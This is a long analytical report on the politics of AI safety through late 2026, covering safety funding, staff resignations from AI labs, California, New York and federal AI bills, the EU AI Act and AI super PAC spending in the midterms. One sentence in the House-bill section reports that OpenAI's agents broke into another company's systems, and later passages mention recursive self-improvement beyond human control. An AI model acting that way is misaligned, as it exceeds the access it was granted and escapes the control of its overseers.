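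The risk that warnings about AI will draw money and people into the race looks smaller now, at least for companies. ChatGPT had already shown investors that there was money in AI, so another warning from a campaigner could add little. Two companies founded after its release still resemble the older pattern, in which concern about AI risk led people to start AI companies. Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the open letter asking for a pause. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found Safe Superintelligence, which raised $3 billion within a year.

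### How much has gone into safety

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People working full time on reducing catastrophic AI risk | About 400 | About 1,100 |
| Yearly budget of Britain's AI safety institute | No institute | About £66 million |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | About $150 billion | About $400 billion |

The first estimate of staff comes from 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, and the second from the researcher Stephen McAleese. They counted in different ways, so the growth is only approximate. Taken at face value, the number of people nearly tripled in three years, which is impressive until one notices that the capital spending nearly tripled as well. (Not all of that spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but AI accounts for most of the increase.)

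The most visible response to the alarm of 2023 came from governments. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April, a month after the pause letter, and turned it into a safety institute in November. The United States set up its own institute, for which Congress provided only $10 million in the first year. Canada followed in 2024 with C$50 million over five years. No country had a body of this kind before. The warnings were not the only cause, since ministers had also watched ChatGPT arrive, but without the warnings governments might just as easily have only subsidized chips.

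Philanthropic spending on AI safety is a poor guide to public attention because it comes from so few donors. Around 2024, philanthropists gave very roughly $100 million a year, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor. The second-largest source of money had disappeared in November 2022, when Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed, and public concern in 2023 could not quickly replace it. Adding the government institutes brings the total to something like $200 million a year, or one dollar for every 2,000 that the four technology companies put into buildings and equipment.

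That comparison leaves out what the companies spend on safety, which could exceed everything else combined. Through 2025 no frontier company published a yearly figure. OpenAI came closest to a commitment in July 2023, when it promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that computing power. Even an honest budget would be hard to interpret, because the work that made ChatGPT polite could count as safety or as product development, as could Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion.

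Attention may do more for recruitment than for budgets. Bostrom describes a "signaling hazard", in which serious academics, including the most able, avoid a subject because cranks like it. AI risk had this problem for years. After hundreds of professors signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, young researchers could work on the subject with much less risk to their reputations. Nobody has measured how many did so for that reason, though the timing of the field's growth is consistent with this explanation.

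It is too soon to know how the September 2026 surge in attention affected safety budgets, but one large commitment has followed. In October the governments of Canada and Germany promised more than $200 million to LawZero, a Montreal non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, according to its founder, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (Bengio 2026). LawZero had started in 2025 with about $30 million from donors. The new money matches a year of the philanthropic and government spending described above. At their 2025 rate, the four technology companies spend the same amount every four or five hours. Officials had probably begun negotiating before September, and the surge may have helped them finish.

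More money for safety could come from people who have profited from the race. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company's share offering should make that money easier to spend. If much of it goes to safety, the field's main funders will be people who both warned about AI and grew rich by building it. Safety organisations would then depend on donors whose company they may need to criticise.

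### Should worried people work at AI companies?

AI companies employ many of the people who are most worried about AI, and they continue to attract more. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the move of a researcher who had led a team studying the potential impact of advanced AI and joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

In the autumn of 2026, by contrast, several people left AI companies. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, having led the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay in *The Atlantic*, Robinson criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then fixing them. The essay argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable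 (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models didn't outgrow its ability to manage them (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

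Five days later Bengio published an open letter asking people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argues that their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting, writing that LawZero and groups like it lack time and "people like you". He therefore has a stake in the argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

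Those who stay at AI companies have a respectable case, because someone has to test the models and insiders are best placed to do it. In the same week that Robinson left, OpenAI shelved a model that had failed its own safety tests, which it could hardly have done if everyone able to run such tests had resigned. CA23 (2026) criticizes Anthropic at length in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* but grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success gives it influence over policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Whether such a company is worth working for depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. A better company helps a great deal if careful engineering is enough, but it may reach the same disaster as the others if nobody knows how to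 control superintelligence.

Many insiders suspect that it has drawn them into the race. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and has stayed, wrote that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan" for superintelligence (reproduced in Antonin (2026), *Good people refuse to do bad things*). Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they believe less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton thinks competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, and left for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems.

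The argument about less conscientious replacements is stronger for some jobs than for others. Someone who looks for dangerous flaws before release may prevent harm by finding one that a careless successor would miss. Someone who makes training more efficient speeds up the race however conscientious they are, and a careless but equally skilled successor would speed it up no more. Robinson and Benton did the first kind of work, and Jacob Coxon and Zarkesh did the second. So the case for leaving is strongest for worried people who build capabilities, and Bengio's letter would have been more persuasive if it had distinguished them from the people who check the results.

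A steady loss of the most worried staff would also change a company even if nobody changed their mind, because the people left to decide what counts as safe enough would be more relaxed on average. Outsiders can't easily replace inside testers, since they need access to models that only the companies have, and what a departed employee knows goes out of date within months.

People can also be heard without resigning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that earlier departures had produced similar warnings, but in September important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed. Their agreement probably added as much to the warning's credibility as the resignation did, because the company couldn't dismiss them as disgruntled former employees. But speaking out from inside a company only works where employees can do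 so safely. OpenAI reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information in the weeks before Robinson left. Bot Mutiny notes that no connection with Robinson's resignation has been reported, but other employees will have noticed the dismissals.

Public attention seems to have affected what these people said more than where they worked. Benton and Zarkesh had both left Anthropic by about the end of August, before the surge. Benton had planned to explain the decision later, but Coxon's resignation prompted Benton to write about it within days. Zarkesh published in November, feeling "compelled to speak up" by recent events. A large audience gave people who had already decided to leave a reason to explain why, and their explanations gave the public details about the companies that no outside campaigner could have supplied.

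## Does public concern turn into regulation?

By early December 2026, California and New York had laws aimed at catastrophic AI risk, and Congress had passed none. The biggest effect of public concern so far has probably been to stop Congress from overruling the states. Laws on frontier AI that the public made stricter are much harder to find.

### When governments follow public opinion

Large majorities often fail to get what they want because few of their members pay attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made their rules on hostile takeovers. Company managers generally got the rules they wanted. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians risked nothing by deferring to managers, who also knew more about it than most officials did. Culpepper calls this "quiet politics".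 But once executive pay became a public scandal, politicians had to worry about voters, and expertise and lobbying counted for less.

So salience matters more than opinion, and until about 2023 frontier AI was an ideal subject for quiet politics. When the Senate first examined AI at length after ChatGPT, Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held much of the discussion in closed meetings with executives and other invited experts. This led to a list of recommendations but no major law. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the closed meetings a consequential mistake, and they also objected at the time.

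Quiet politics doesn't always favor companies over safety. ControlAI won over British parliamentarians in private, and experts who want measures that companies would accept may do better without public attention. But companies would lose a great deal from a limit on how fast they can build more capable models, and quiet politics gives them most of the advantages on that issue.

Studies of American policy disagree about how much majority opinion affects it. In 1983, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro examined 357 shifts in public opinion since 1935. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often if the shift was large and the issue salient. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that the views of middle-income Americans had almost no effect once they accounted for what affluent people and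 interest groups wanted. Critics replied that affluent and middle-income people agreed on about nine proposals in ten, which makes their influence hard to separate, and that middle-income people got the outcome they wanted on 47% of the rest. The two groups may differ on AI, since Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes cared less about safety relative to innovation.

Gilens and Page also found that the American system is slow to change policy. Even proposals with 80% support became policy only about 43% of the time. At that rate, the independent safety standards that 86% of respondents supported in Quinnipiac's September poll had a slightly worse than even chance of becoming policy within several years. The lack of a federal law after three months is therefore weak evidence that public concern doesn't lead to regulation.

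### California and New York

In August 2024, California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and could have faced civil penalties if a model caused harm, according to Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium*.

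Polls by supporters of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, found large majorities in favour. A poll for the state Chamber of Commerce, which described the bill in its opponents' terms, found more opposition than support, so many Californians probably had no settled view. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did several of the state's Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated the largest models regardless of how they were used and ignored smaller models that might be dangerous. The same month, he signed bills against election deepfakes and unauthorised digital copies of performers.

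A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. Fitzgerald's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* describes these catastrophes as harm involving dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for companies that spend billions on computing.

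Public concern can't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, because it changed much less than the bills did. After the veto, he appointed a panel of experts, and SB 53 drew on their recommendations. Most leading companies already published some kind of safety plan, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was also weakened before it became law. The state senate passed it almost unanimously in June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law, cut the fines and dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed while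 modest ones that match industry practice became law.

This is roughly what to expect when public concern is widespread but shallow. Such concern makes politicians want to sign a law, but few voters will notice which provisions the governor's lawyers removed. Still, a law that mirrors industry practice can help coordination. A company that already publishes its safety plan loses nothing by complying, and it no longer has to wonder whether a rival will drop its own plan to save time.

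California has since gone a little further, enacting two more bills about outside checks on AI, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The legislature finishes voting at the end of August, so it passed both before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

### How Congress nearly overruled the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by one vote. The bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which had drawn so little attention that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known it was there. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

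In between, many people learned about the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to drop it, saying it would take away their power to protect their citizens, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Tennessee wanted to keep its law protecting musicians from AI imitations. Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that a moratorium would let companies sell products that "encourage suicide" (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). On the other side, a lobbying group backed by Meta told reporters it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements for the moratorium, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

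The defeat of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws was not inevitable, despite the 99–1 vote to remove it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had offered Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and artists' voices. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the compromise had momentum until Blackburn backed out. Cruz said it could otherwise have "passed easily". After the deal collapsed, its supporters had no reason to cast a losing vote, and Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium.

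Public concern did change the outcome for the moratorium, but it worked through a few Republicans and was about children and country singers. People worried about superintelligence still benefited. According to Reason Foundation, the moratorium would probably have blocked another bill like SB 1047, and it would also have threatened SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Concern about identifiable victims has also produced a federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and no powerful company needed to defend such images. As of May 2026, it was the only enacted measure listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics.

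The administration kept trying to override state AI laws. *AI regulation delays plague Congress* (Everett, 2025) reports that Republicans were too divided to put a moratorium into the annual defence bill. So President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 instead. Its two main tools are a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the loss of some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and the privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

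In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The request divided Republicans over children's safety, copyright and data centers, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). States had enacted 131 AI laws in 2025, by an industry count. Each new law gave companies more reason to want federal regulation, and together these laws did more to create that demand than any opinion poll.

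### The White House vetting plan

The Trump administration changed its attitude to frontier AI in spring 2026, and voters had little to do with it. Officials had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding security flaws. In early June, Trump signed an order suggesting that companies give the government their latest models for a 30-day review before release (Semafor, *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*).

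The order came three months before the September surge of concern, and the polls had moved little that spring, so officials seem to have reacted directly to what the model could do. The review is also voluntary, so a company that thought a rival was about to release first could skip it. Even this mild proposal met notable resistance inside the administration.

### The House bill and the price of a federal law

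On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish their approach to catastrophic risks, issue a safety report before each new frontier model and report accidents to a centre in the Commerce Department. In exchange, federal law would preempt state laws on AI development for three years.

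Both sides criticized the exchange. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock considered the draft the best federal proposal so far on frontier safety but thought its preemption, as written, would do more harm than good. Party leaders also told reporters they wanted something more robust (Boudreaux, *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework*, 2026).

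Bullock's objection implies that public concern could backfire. If voters want Congress to act but can't tell a strong law from a weak one, they may be satisfied with a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws. That law would be more popular than the existing patchwork of state laws, even though it would make people less safe.

The sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would let the government restrict a frontier model in an emergency, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. Representative Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify its order. Two days before the bill was introduced, OpenAI had admitted that its agents had broken into another company's systems, and Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)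 counts two more frontier AI bills that week. The incident made all three bills more newsworthy, but the House draft was already seven weeks old by then.

### September's alarm reaches Congress

*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 10 September 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's warning that AI might kill everyone "jolted awake" some members of Congress. People close to the talks said that a bill by Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. According to Reuters reporting cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could appeal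 to a federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators were still arguing over who should test the models.

These are much stronger powers than those in the June order, and it is tempting to credit the alarm. IAPP does, in effect, describing the bill as motivated largely by Coxon's resignation. But Gold had called it "in-the-works", and companies and advocacy groups were already giving Senate staff their comments on the text. Cruz had even scheduled a committee session on AI before the August recess, then cancelled it to concentrate on child safety. The resignation probably sped up negotiations that had other origins. (The cancelled session is also a small piece of evidence that popular concerns about AI can crowd out catastrophic risk when a committee has limited time.)

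The urgency lasted less than a week. On 16 September, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before November's midterm elections as "essentially shut". *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) gives most of the reasons.

- Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Republicans had little to gain from sending him a bill he didn't want.
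- House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China.
- Neither party had agreed on a plan. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that would handle the Senate bill, wasn't in the talks and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.
- The Senate had only a short time left before the election, and other business to finish.

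Companies weren't openly blocking a law, as they might in one of Culpepper's cases. OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that Congress should prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". But the companies wanted relief from state laws, the issue that split both parties.

Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers of Congress, and their voters were less worried about the pace of AI than Democratic voters were. A Republican leader who ignored the issue was ignoring a worry shared by about half of the party's voters, but few of those voters ranked AI among their top concerns.

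The immediate effect was mostly on what politicians said. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, cited Trahan's bill as an example of the party's work on AI, although the bill's preemption clause put off some Democrats. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to pass by unanimous consent a bill requiring a "kill switch" that companies would control. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a full House vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

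Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development. A pause has respectable support in polls, but no Republican leader would have let it come to a vote. If the proposal had any practical value, it was probably in making a duty of care look moderate by comparison.

### After the election

Democrats won both chambers in November, and AI safety became part of their argument over who should lead the Senate. John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates that the party had "a two-year audition" to deliver on affordability, accountability and AI safety. He asked for independent testing and a select committee on AI, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors without people in control (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, the challenger, answered with a plan for mandatory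 independent evaluations and legal liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

Schumer beat Van Hollen by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December and said that voters had asked for "economic populism" (Rosenberg (2026), in *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises ‘Economic Populism’*). Many other issues affected the vote, so it doesn't show what senators think about AI safety. But the letter shows that an ambitious politician thinks the subject can win votes, which is how public opinion usually gets into legislation. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. That result combines concern about superintelligence with concern about electricity bills, so politicians can interpret it as support for acting on either one.

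The original agreement between the FRONTIER Act's two House sponsors is breaking down. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline of the bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one, much as they can set a minimum wage above the national level. The bill as introduced would bar states from adding their own new requirements for audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Companies like the original because it would give them a single set of rules, while a floor would leave most of the current patchwork of state laws in place.

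Trahan's change is the best candidate for a case of voters making a frontier AI bill stricter. If they did, they did so indirectly, by giving Democrats a House majority that no longer has to offer preemption to win Republican support. How much AI contributed to that majority is a separate question.

| Federal measure | Main terms | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House order, June | 30-day government review before release | Signed, but voluntary |
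| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Disclosure, audits, emergency orders; limits new state laws | Not passed |
| Trahan's November version | The same field, with stricter state laws allowed | Outline only |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Duty of care, power to block releases; overrides state laws | Not passed; Thune loses control of the agenda in January |
| Sanders's proposal | Ban on superintelligence, pause in development | Not passed |
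| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Energy Department tests for risks including loss of control | Not passed |

Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to start again. Senate Democrats want to move quickly, according to *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (Associated Press, 2026). With 56 seats, they will need four Republicans to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that most bills must survive, and eleven to help override a veto. Concern among Republican voters may therefore matter more to the next bill than further concern among Democrats.

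### Europe regulated first, with a calmer public

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, when hardly any voters had an opinion about AI. The proposal dealt with particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, and officials drafted it through the usual process of consultations and heavy lobbying. A broad and binding AI law evidently did not require a large public movement.

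The EU AI Act's rules on catastrophic risk came later, though. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Governments and members of the European Parliament worked on them through 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became famous and prominent scientists signed public warnings. In April 2023 a dozen members, including the Parliament's two lead negotiators, promised rules for very powerful AI in response to the open letter calling for a pause. That November France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation instead, partly to protect European start-ups. The Parliament resisted, and the final law requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue.

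The warnings thus helped change a law that was already in progress, by convincing a few dozen legislators rather than voters. Having a bill to amend mattered a lot. American legislators faced the same chatbots and letters in 2023 but had no comparable bill.

Countries where people worry more about AI don't consistently have stricter AI laws. Britons are more pessimistic about AI than most Western Europeans, and their government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. People may also not defend a law they never demanded. In November 2025, after companies complained about the burden, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, and most European voters probably never heard about it.

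## Does attention provoke industry opposition and partisan division?

Attention to AI risk has provoked industry opposition, mainly by leading to bills. The industry's largest political fund opened in August 2025, a year before the surge of public alarm. State legislatures were already passing safety laws, and the Senate had just refused to override them.

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little to gain or lose. An investor who could lose a billion dollars to a new rule will pay for lobbyists, while a voter who would be slightly safer under the rule won't. But the investor has no reason to spend anything until a costly rule looks possible.

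Parties may then take opposing sides. Donors who dislike one party's bills can give to the other. Once party leaders have picked a position, many loyal voters adopt it, as they did on climate change.

In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, says the fund was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws and might not otherwise exist. A trade group has some reason to blame a company that broke with its industry, but the timing fits his account. If Kovacevich is right, keeping quiet in public would not have avoided the fight, because a bill threatens a company just as much when few voters have heard of it.

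### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC may not coordinate its spending with candidates, and it must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. Nonprofits that work alongside super PACs can usually keep their donors secret.

The industry's fund, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The fund aimed to secure a single national framework that would override state laws and to defeat legislators who pushed for tougher rules, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

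Public First, which wanted binding rules for frontier companies, launched a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections. Both networks had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so neither was trying to make AI a partisan issue.

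Published totals for AI election spending vary because they count different things. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports $72.3 million in federal filings up to 6 November, with $27.9 million from Leading the Future's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules. The writer Molly White's tracker, which Stan cites, shows $79 million. Another total, about $110 million, is close to what the groups had raised rather than spent. By August they had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*), and some had also spent on state races.

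Public First claims to have spent more than $63 million, which is more than the filings show for all the groups on its side combined. Most of the difference is probably issue advertising and lobbying that its nonprofit paid for and the filings leave out. Even counting only the spending in the filings, supporters of regulation outspent opponents by about eight to five. Campaigners against an industry rarely have that advantage, and these had it partly because people who work at AI companies funded them.

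### The Alex Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law. When he ran for an open Manhattan seat in Congress, Leading the Future made him its main target. The group claimed in an early advertisement that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU (2026). Public First then paid for advertisements supporting him.

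By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on Bores, about $8 million attacking him and the rest defending him. Rogelberg's higher figure of $27 million covers more of the groups that supported Bores. Micah Lasher, another assembly member, won the Democratic primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

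Both networks got a poor return on their spending. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future had therefore helped replace one supporter of AI regulation with another, while Public First had spent even more and couldn't claim to have elected a champion.

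Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argued that the attacks had backfired. Bores was polling in single digits before they began and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. But the same voters also saw an even larger advertising campaign in his favour, so the backlash can't explain all of his gains.

Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly sending a message to other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted legislators to fear writing an AI bill, and Public First wanted them to know that someone would defend them if they did. If the attack on Bores was meant to deter other legislators, it failed in California, where they passed two more bills on outside checks of AI that summer.

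### The November results

Gage distinguishes another group of super PACs from Public First and calls them AI populists. Their funders include technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and they spent their money opposing candidates rather than supporting them.

| Network | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Safe seats, and a Democrat in Florida's 25th district | Republicans in the South Carolina Senate race, Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st |
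| Public First | Four Democrats for the House, and Republican Senator Pete Ricketts in Nebraska | Four Republicans for the House |
| AI populists | All ten candidates they opposed lost | None |

Leading the Future's biggest loss was in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. (Gage credits the populists with 11 wins out of 11, but two groups were both counting Jon Husted of Ohio.)

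The results in the table mostly reflect a victory for Democrats, not for AI safety. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and had, by some measures, their best result since Watergate. Gage names 15 Republicans whom the three AI networks spent money to support or oppose in notable races. Seven of the eight who had a network's support lost, as did all seven whom the networks only opposed. The only winner, Ricketts, was running against an independent. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat and Public First backed the Republican, and the Democrat won there too.

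The defeat of Jimmy Gomez of California is the best evidence that the money mattered, because he lost despite being a Democrat. But one race is weak evidence, and he may have lost for other reasons.

Other figures from the election have similar problems. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by publication were AI "boosters", judged by their votes and statements. Newsweek doesn't compare the losers with the Republicans who won, so the figure doesn't show whether boosters were more likely to lose.

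Overall win rates are even less informative, because a super PAC can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t*).

### Did voters care about AI?

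In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But when Republican pollster Brent Buchanan asked people after the election what had driven their vote, AI came last with 1%, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a *New York Times*/Siena poll from before the election in which fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as their most important issue.

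These results are compatible. A voter can call many issues a major factor but name only one as the most important, and even in the exit poll more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.

Campaigns, which have their own polling, acted as if AI could win some votes. Hashim and colleagues found that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. Most of these mentions were about tax breaks for developers, though an advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that a few voters who care intensely can matter more than many who care a little, as with guns and abortion. AI may become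 that kind of issue, but the November results don't show that it is one yet.

### How the industry changed its tactics

After the Bores race, the industry became much more cautious. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, most of it in competitive races. Sledge reports that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and attributes the change to public anger about data centers and jobs. The safety side kept spending freely, and Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported a surge in mid-October.

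Many of the industry's advertisements didn't argue for its position on AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, describes one that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The industry would presumably have mentioned AI more often if it thought voters were on its side. But candidates who win with this help still know who paid for it, so the money can buy goodwill without changing voters' views on AI.

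In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent and says it is committed to 2028. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto now talks about a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails", though the phrase doesn't commit anyone to much. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicts that companies will tone down their opposition because they have to deal with a Democratic Congress. They seem likely to do so in public, but they could still fight over the details of a bill in private, where Culpepper's work suggests they are strongest.

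So public attention seems to have weakened the industry's opposition more than it strengthened it. The opposition had already formed in response to bills, and as voters grew angrier, the industry increasingly wanted its spending to go unnoticed.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules that benefit them, such as rules that make it harder for new competitors to start up. In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". In September 2026, he described the AI panic as a ploy by major players and suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

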